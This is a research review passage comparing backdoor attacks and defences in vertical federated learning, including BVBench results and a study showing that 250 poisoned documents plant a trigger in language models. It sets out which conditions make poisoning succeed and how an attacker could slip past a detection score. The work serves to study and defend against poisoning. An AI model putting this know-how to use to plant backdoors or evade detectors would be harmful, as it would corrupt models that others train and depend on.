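As published, the voting rule never discards an embedding when there are only two parties, which Xuan and colleagues describe as the usual case in practice. An embedding must receive more than one vote to be discarded, and with two parties it can receive only one. With four parties, all three of the others must vote against an embedding before the active party discards it. Changing the threshold wouldn't fully solve the two-party problem. If one embedding suggests a dog and the other an aeroplane, the active party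 can't tell from the disagreement which is false unless it supplied one of them itself.

### Finding the trigger and retraining the top model

Universal Backdoor Defense, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, repairs the top model once instead of checking every query. The active party keeps the training embeddings and sets aside clean samples equal to 5 per cent of the training set. It then treats each class in turn as the possible target:

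1. It takes the training samples of that class that the model classifies correctly and divides their embeddings into two clusters.
2. It assumes that the smaller cluster is poisoned. The difference between this cluster's average and the average of the clean samples is its estimate of the trigger.
3. It adds the estimated trigger to clean samples of other classes and counts how many the model now assigns to the suspected class.

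The active party takes the class with the highest count as the target, then retrains the top model to give the correct label with or without the estimated trigger. An extra loss term keeps the average and variance of the values inside the network close to those from normal training.

With two parties, this reduced VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 from almost 100 to 1 per cent, with no real change in accuracy. On CINIC-10 it reduced the success rate to 6 per cent, but accuracy also fell from 75 to 72 per cent. It reduced the success rate of gradient replacement from 94 to 2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 88 to 11 per cent on CINIC-10.

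The CINIC-10 result is odd because the clustering barely worked. It caught 53 per cent of VILLAIN's poisoned samples but also flagged 44 per cent of clean ones. The result may be due mostly to the comparison with clean data. Chen, Xiang and colleagues set VILLAIN's poison rate to 5 per cent. If that is a share of all samples, half of the target class carried the trigger, and even a random half of the class would differ from the clean samples by about half the trigger on average. The defender wouldn't have this advantage against an attack that poisoned fewer samples.

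The method therefore needs clean embeddings. Zhao and colleagues object that the active party can't count on having them, because it can check a sample's label but gets the embedding from the passive party, which may be the attacker. They make the same objection to all four specialised defences in BVBench, including VFLIP, whose reference data come from a training run that may be poisoned.

### How the defences did in BVBench

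Zhao and colleagues tested eight defences on the five datasets with natural feature splits. The four specialised methods were VFLIP, Universal Backdoor Defense, VFLMonitor, which uses each party's most likely classes, and GBD, which detects triggered queries. The other four were general techniques, namely pruning gradients, adding noise to them, normalising embeddings and randomly dropping parts of embeddings.

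They also measured *utility recovery*, the macro-F1 of the defended model on triggered samples, scored against their true labels. A defence that stops the model from classifying a bad loan application as "approve" has not fully succeeded if the answer is still wrong. The table gives the results on Vehicle in per cent, averaged over all nine attacks and all targets. A trigger with no effect would score about 33.

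| Defence | Main-task accuracy (macro-F1) | Attack success | Utility recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 74 | 36 |
| VFLIP | 22 | 34 | 21 |
| VFLMonitor | 63 | 29 | 32 |
| Universal Backdoor Defense | 83 | 72 | 32 |
| GBD | 81 | 38 | 32 |
| Gradient pruning | 85 | 67 | 40 |
| Gradient noise | 83 | 57 | 54 |
| Embedding normalisation | 85 | 74 | 43 |
| Embedding dropout | 85 | 75 | 42 |

VFLMonitor and GBD largely stopped the trigger from producing the target label, but the model classified triggered samples slightly less accurately than it had without a defence. The two defences mostly replaced the attacker's wrong label with another wrong label. This matters less for GBD, which is designed to detect triggered queries, not correct them. GBD was also the most consistent of the eight defences, reducing attack success on all five datasets and never lowering accuracy by much more than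 four points.

Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that no defence restores correct predictions is too strong for NUS-WIDE, where VFLMonitor reached a recovery of 73 per cent, close to its main-task accuracy of 77 per cent. Gradient noise reached a recovery of 72 per cent, with main-task accuracy of 76 per cent. NUS-WIDE has only two classes, so a defence that moves a prediction away from the wrong label gives the right one. Gradient noise reduced main-task accuracy far more on other datasets, such as PTB-XL, where accuracy fell from 42 to 14 per cent.

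The low attack success rate against VFLIP is misleading. On NUS-WIDE, the attack success rate was 50 per cent, and main-task accuracy and recovery were both 41.94 per cent. A model that always predicted the more common label would produce these figures if that label covered about 72 per cent of samples. Triggers would not affect such a model, but it would be useless as a classifier. Cho and colleagues saw accuracy fall by only a few points, so VFLIP's autoencoder may not have suited BVBench's networks and data.

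A tendency to fall back on one label would also explain why VFLIP protected some classes and not others. On Satellite, it reduced the attack's success rate to below 10 per cent for three of the four target classes but increased it for the most common class. Gradient noise and embedding normalisation showed a similar pattern. An average over classes can therefore hide that a defence makes the easiest class to target even more vulnerable.

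Universal Backdoor Defense had almost no effect on Vehicle, although it had nearly eliminated VILLAIN in its original tests. It relies on the trigger adding roughly the same pattern to every embedding, which is true of VILLAIN but less true of triggers that pass through a bottom model. VILLAIN hardly worked in BVBench, so the defence had little to remove from the attack it suits best.

Most defences gave little protection against two attackers with the same target. Some also need tuning that the active party can't do in practice. For example, VFLMonitor's results depend heavily on how many likely classes it considers for each party, and choosing that number well requires examples of the attack.

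### Successful attacks are easy to spot

Zhao and colleagues also measured how unusual triggered embeddings look. They take the largest absolute value in an embedding, $r(x)$, and compare it with the values that the same party sent in training:

$$S(x) = \min\big(1,\; 2\,(1 - F(r(x)))\big)$$

$F(r)$ is the share of training embeddings whose largest value is no greater than $r$. An embedding scores 1 if its largest value is at or below the median for training embeddings, and 0.02 if its largest value exceeds that of 99 per cent of them.

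They then calculated how often a triggered embedding looks more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure was close to 1 for highly successful attacks, but only about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks with success rates below 20 per cent. The score worked almost as well when the active party compared an embedding with the whole training set instead of with its own class, so it can be used on new queries whose labels are unknown. It also applies to each party separately, so it can identify which party sent the triggered embedding.

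This is promising because the attacks need a strong signal to override the other parties' features, and strong signals tend to be conspicuous. But the experiment measures how well the score ranks embeddings, and a defence also needs a threshold for flagging them. Suppose one query in 10,000 carries a trigger, and the active party's threshold catches all of these but also flags 1 per cent of clean queries. Out of a million queries, it would flag 100 triggered ones and about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The active party would then have to refuse the flagged queries or answer them without the suspect's features.

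The attackers also weren't trying to evade this score. A passive party supplies all the embeddings that define its normal range, so it could widen the range by sending some large values throughout training. It could also spread the trigger thinly over many elements, as VILLAIN does, which may hardly affect the largest value. The BVBench results don't show whether the score would catch such a trigger, because VILLAIN was one of the attacks that failed in that benchmark.

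## When a trigger becomes tied to the target label: the cases compared

Accurate selection turns the trigger into evidence for the target label, as in the log-odds calculation, but attacks with similar precision have had very different success rates. Success also depends on how many samples carry the trigger, where the attacker puts it, and how much contrary evidence it has to outweigh.

### Poison rates as numbers of images

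CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class, so 1 per cent of all samples and 10 per cent of the target class are both 500 images. This table converts the published rates for that dataset into numbers of images. Each attack involved two parties unless the first column gives another number.

| Attack | Reported rate | Images with the trigger | Share of the target class | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
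| TECB | 0.1% of labels known | 50 | 1% | over 97% |
| Naseri's BadVFL | 1% of the target class | 50 | 1% | 61% |
| Naseri's BadVFL | 10% of the target class | 500 | 10% | 85% |
| Xuan's BadVFL, no overwriting | 1% of all samples | 500 | 10% | 46% |
| Xuan's BadVFL | 1% of all samples | 500 | 10% | 95% |
| Xuan's trigger, rerun by Cho and colleagues, four parties | 10% of the target class | 500 | 10% | 31% |
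| VILLAIN, rerun by Cho and colleagues, four parties | 10% of the target class | 500 | 10% | 87% |
| VILLAIN | 1% of all submitted embeddings | 500 or more | 10% or more | 99% |
| Naseri's BadVFL | 50% of the target class | 2,500 | 50% | 93% |

The VILLAIN entry is a minimum because Bai and colleagues count embeddings over all of training, so an attacker that starts late can poison more images in each pass.

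With 500 poisoned images, success rates range from 31 to 99 per cent, so the number of images explains little of the difference between attacks. TECB did better with 50 images than Naseri's BadVFL did with 2,500, probably because TECB's attacker trains the trigger.

The conversion also depends on the number of classes. If there are $C$ equal classes, 1 per cent of all samples equals $C$ per cent of one class. Zhao and colleagues reused CIFAR-10 settings on datasets that the original papers didn't cover. For Xuan's BadVFL, a rate of 1 per cent equals about 2 per cent of an average class on NUS-WIDE, which has two classes, and 18 per cent on KUHAR, which has 18. KUHAR had fewer poisoned samples, about 200 compared with up to 2,700 on NUS-WIDE, so the same rate produced two quite different attacks. The attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time on NUS-WIDE and 7 per cent on KUHAR.

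### Why more poison helps some attacks and hurts another

Attack success rose with the poison rate for Bai and Naseri, but Xuan and colleagues saw it fall on ImageNet when more than 3 per cent of all samples were poisoned. In their ImageNet experiments 1 per cent was 100 images, so the fall began at about 300 poisoned images. Naseri's BadVFL worked well with 500 on CIFAR-10, so 300 is not too many in itself.

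The attacks differ in how each extra poisoned sample affects the attacker's ordinary features. VILLAIN adds a pattern to an embedding and leaves the rest of it intact. Poisoning more samples therefore gives the top model more examples of the trigger without making the attacker's ordinary features much less reliable.

In Xuan's BadVFL, each overwritten sample gives the top model another example of the trigger, but it can also train the model to rely less on the attacker's half. This drawback may eventually outweigh the benefit of another example.

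The misleading features in Naseri's BadVFL always come from the source class, so adding poisoned samples trains the top model on inputs close to those the attacker will send at test time.

### Does the count matter, or the share?

All three papers varied the poison rate on datasets of fixed size, so the number of poisoned samples and their share of the data rose together. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, where they trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

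The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues got similar results when they halved and doubled the clean text for their two smaller models, so the finding doesn't depend only on larger models learning from fewer examples.

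The results from Naseri and colleagues suggest that this doesn't carry over to vertical learning. If it did, a company couldn't protect itself by training on more customers. The table converts the study's poisoning budgets to numbers of images on three datasets and gives the attack's success rate for each number.

| Share of the target class | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 images, 47% | 50 images, 61% | 180 images, 55% |
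| 5% | 25 images, 64% | 250 images, 72% | 900 images, 61% |
| 10% | 50 images, 78% | 500 images, 85% | 1,800 images, 74% |
| 50% | 250 images, 84% | 2,500 images, 93% | 9,000 images, 82% |

Within each row, the number of images varies by a factor of 36, but success never varies by more than 14 points. Fifty images on CIFAR-100 worked better than 1,800 on CINIC-10.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the most useful pair to compare because both have 50,000 training images. With 50 poisoned images, or 0.1 per cent of either training set, the attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 78 per cent on CIFAR-100. With 250 poisoned images, the rates were 72 and 84 per cent. One difference between the datasets is the number of clean images left in the target class, which is 4,950 on CIFAR-10 and 450 on CIFAR-100 when 50 are poisoned.

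This is only suggestive, because CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes, its clean model makes more mistakes, and each result comes from a single randomly chosen pair of classes. A proper test would keep 500 poisoned images and change only the number of clean images in the target class.

The poisoned share of the target class should matter in a clean-label attack, because the clean samples in that class reinforce the ordinary features that compete with the trigger. In the language-model experiment, the attacker writes both the trigger and the gibberish, and nothing in ordinary text predicts gibberish, so clean documents don't compete with the trigger in the same way. That attack is closer to one with false labels, for which Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 images.

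A poisoned document also carries much more poison than a poisoned image. Each document contains 400 to 900 gibberish tokens, and the model has to predict every one, so 250 documents supply at least 100,000 predictions. An image supplies one prediction per pass, so Naseri's attacker, who poisons 500 images for the last 40 of 100 rounds, supplies 20,000.

Souly and colleagues also found that an attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell in the same batch. They suggest that the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. With 128 images per batch, 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images would appear in about 283 of the 391 batches in each pass, and 2,500 would appear in nearly all of them, so five times as many images would give only 38 per cent more poisoned updates. This may partly explain why Naseri's attack gained 24 points between 50 and 500 images but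 only 8 between 500 and 2,500, though its success rate was also nearing the maximum.

Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German. This probably carries over to split and vertical learning, so a passive party would benefit from poisoning until training ends, if it can tell when that will be.

### Three meanings of an important feature

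Naseri's attacker places its trigger where the loss gradient is high, Bai's uses the embedding elements with the highest variance, and Xuan's uses the centre of the image. All three papers call these places important to the model, but they measure different things.

An element's gradient and variance can be unrelated. Suppose the score for the target label is linear, with each element $x$ adding $wx$. The gradient of the score with respect to $x$ is then the weight $w$, while the variance depends only on how much $x$ changes from sample to sample.

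| Element | Weight | Standard deviation | Effect of adding 1 | Effect of adding 0.4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing by gradient picks A, which is best for a trigger of fixed size, while choosing by variance picks C, which has no effect on the score. If the trigger's size depends on each element's normal variation, B is the best choice because it has the largest product of weight and standard deviation.

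VILLAIN's attacker could avoid elements like C because the active party already sends it a gradient for every element of its embedding. The attacker could multiply each element's typical gradient size by that element's standard deviation and rank the elements by the result. Bai and colleagues use the standard deviation alone.

The magnitude of VILLAIN's trigger is proportional to the average standard deviation of the elements it covers, so choosing high-variance elements also makes the trigger larger. A comparison with randomly chosen elements would therefore show the value of placement only if the trigger's magnitude stayed the same. The comparison between replacement and additive triggers can't show the value of placement, because several other things also changed. The attack still works when the trigger covers all 64 elements, which leaves no placement to choose.

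Embedding length may also have affected the retest. Zhao and colleagues used 512 elements for images, so a trigger that filled Bai's whole embedding would cover only an eighth of theirs. If their version of VILLAIN kept a trigger of the original length, the smaller coverage may have contributed to its failure.

Naseri and colleagues compared saliency-based and random placement of input-space triggers, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saliency, since a simpler rule could also avoid the background. They seem to have used one random area per run, whereas the saliency map gives a different position for each image. A trigger that stays in one place is probably easier to learn, and if so, the comparison understates the benefit of a good position.

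Naseri and colleagues add that a sensitive area doesn't necessarily contribute most to accuracy. In the linear example, a black pixel with value 0 adds nothing to the score whatever its weight, but turning it white can change the score a lot. This may be why placing the trigger with the saliency map lowered main-task accuracy by only one point compared with random placement.

The comparison by Xuan and colleagues is cleaner, since they moved the same trigger between the centre and two corners. They attribute the centre's advantage to its greater influence and to the trigger covering original features there. The first explanation is more convincing. On CIFAR-10 the square covers 16 of the attacker's 512 pixels, and the attacker has already overwritten its half of each poisoned training sample, so covering the original features could help only at test time.

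### Reducing the competition from ordinary features

A well-placed trigger can still fail because the model can already predict the label from the target class's ordinary features. Overwriting is the best-supported remedy because Xuan and colleagues tested it while keeping the selection method and trigger the same. Lee and colleagues found a larger effect from replacing the attackers' features with artificial ones, though their five attackers held half of the input.

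LFBA switches the features of only some poisoned samples, so the ordinary features of the others may compete with the trigger. In the retest, LFBA did worse than Xuan's BadVFL on CIFAR-10 and about equally well on the five natural datasets. The two attacks also select samples differently, so the results don't show which treatment of the features is better.

Naseri's attacker instead moves a triggered dog's embedding towards an ordinary cat's, so the attack depends less on the top model learning something new. But in the earlier two-party example, a typical cat embedding from the attacker would only cancel the other party's evidence for a dog, so the attack would succeed about half of the time. The actual success rate of 85 per cent suggests that the top model also learned from the poisoned samples, or that it relied on the attacker for more than half of its evidence.

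Naseri and colleagues varied the budget, timing, size and position of the trigger, but kept the training objective that moves the embeddings, so it is unclear how much that objective adds to the attack. It may also reduce main-task accuracy. With 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about four points in their experiment and by only 0.3 in Xuan's. Both used the same type of bottom network, but their top models and training schedules differed.

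None of these methods changes the other parties' features, which the trigger still has to outweigh at test time.

### The attacker's share of the input

If $K$ parties supply equally strong evidence, an attacker's embedding must have more than $K-1$ times the influence of an honest party's to change the prediction. The table compares this threshold with VILLAIN's results.

| Parties | Influence needed, relative to one honest party | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | ImageNette |
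|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| 4 | 3 | 99% | 85% | 81% |
| 8 | 7 | 66% | 59% | 62% |
| 16 | 15 | 24% | 37% | 37% |

Attack success fell on all three datasets as the number of parties grew, most sharply beyond four, even though the clean model also became less accurate, dropping from 78 to 66 per cent on CIFAR-10. Selection precision fell too, but on CIFAR-10 the earlier comparison at similar precision suggests that this was the smaller problem.

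As the number of parties grows, VILLAIN's success rate falls sooner on small datasets with few features. It fell from 98 per cent with two parties to 77 per cent with six on bank marketing records, and from 100 to 66 per cent on loan records.

An attacker with a small share of the features may be able to make up for it by poisoning more samples. Naseri's BadVFL still succeeded 77 per cent of the time with ten parties on CIFAR-10, but it poisoned 1,000 images and used the easiest pair of classes. Poisoning more samples also requires more label knowledge, because the attacker has to recognise more of the target class without making many mistakes.

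Putting the trigger in the embedding is another way to gain influence, and it helped in the retest on Satellite. But Zhao and colleagues compared attacks that also differ in how they select samples and design triggers.

Bai and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger within VILLAIN and found that the embedding-space trigger largely lost its advantage. With two parties, an input-space trigger of size 3 did about as well on CIFAR-10 as the embedding-space trigger. On CINIC-10, increasing the input-space trigger from size 2 to size 3 raised its success rate from 47 to 99 per cent, so the bottom model may weaken small triggers while letting larger ones through. Bai and colleagues report this test only with two parties, so an embedding-space trigger could still be better for an attacker with a small share.

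A fair comparison must also limit how conspicuous each trigger is, or the larger one has an advantage. *Silent Poisoning* describes one attack in the input space and one in the embedding space, and applies the same kind of stealth constraint to both. The input-space attack uses the returned gradients to make small changes to the attacker's features, without a substitute model. The embedding-space attack moves the attacker's embeddings towards those of the target class, so the attacker presumably needs to know roughly what those embeddings look like. Both attacks have high reported success rates and are difficult to detect. This suggests an input-space trigger need not be weak, but doesn't establish which space is better.

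### The evidence for each condition

The test of overwriting is the best controlled, but it covers only one attack. Results from several attacks support selection precision, though usually something else changed at the same time. In the table, "retest" refers to the retest by Zhao and colleagues.

| Condition | Main evidence | Varied alone? | Did it hold in the retest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate selection | VILLAIN's success rose from 17 to 99% as precision rose from 19 to 96% | No, the number of correctly poisoned samples also rose | Partly: worse labels weakened LFBA on Vehicle, but true labels did not save it on Satellite |
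| More poisoned samples | Helped VILLAIN and Naseri's BadVFL, hurt Xuan's above 3% on ImageNet | Rate yes, but count and share rose together | No separate test |
| Trigger in a high-gradient area | 85% success, against 62% for random areas | Not separated from avoiding the background | No separate test |
| Trigger on high-variance elements | VILLAIN's trigger uses them and succeeded 99% of the time | No | No separate test; VILLAIN as a whole scored about chance on CIFAR-10 |
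| Trigger in the centre of the image | Clearly better than two corners | Yes | No separate test |
| Overwriting the attacker's features | Success rose from 46 to 95% on CIFAR-10 | Yes | No separate test; the full attack scored 57% on CIFAR-10 and 7 to 99% elsewhere |
| Moving embeddings towards the target class | Part of Naseri's BadVFL, which reached 85% | No | No separate test; the full attack scored 15% on CIFAR-10, averaged over all true classes |
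| Trigger in the embedding | Little difference within VILLAIN when the input trigger was large enough | Not fully, because the two triggers' sizes are not comparable | Yes on Satellite, mixed on other datasets |
| A large share of the input | VILLAIN's success fell from 99 to 24% between 2 and 16 parties | No, precision also fell | Broadly: the number of parties strongly affected success on Satellite |
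| Several attackers with one target | Two attackers did about as well as one in Naseri's test | No, their share of the input also doubled | Yes on NUS-WIDE, where a second attacker helped substantially |
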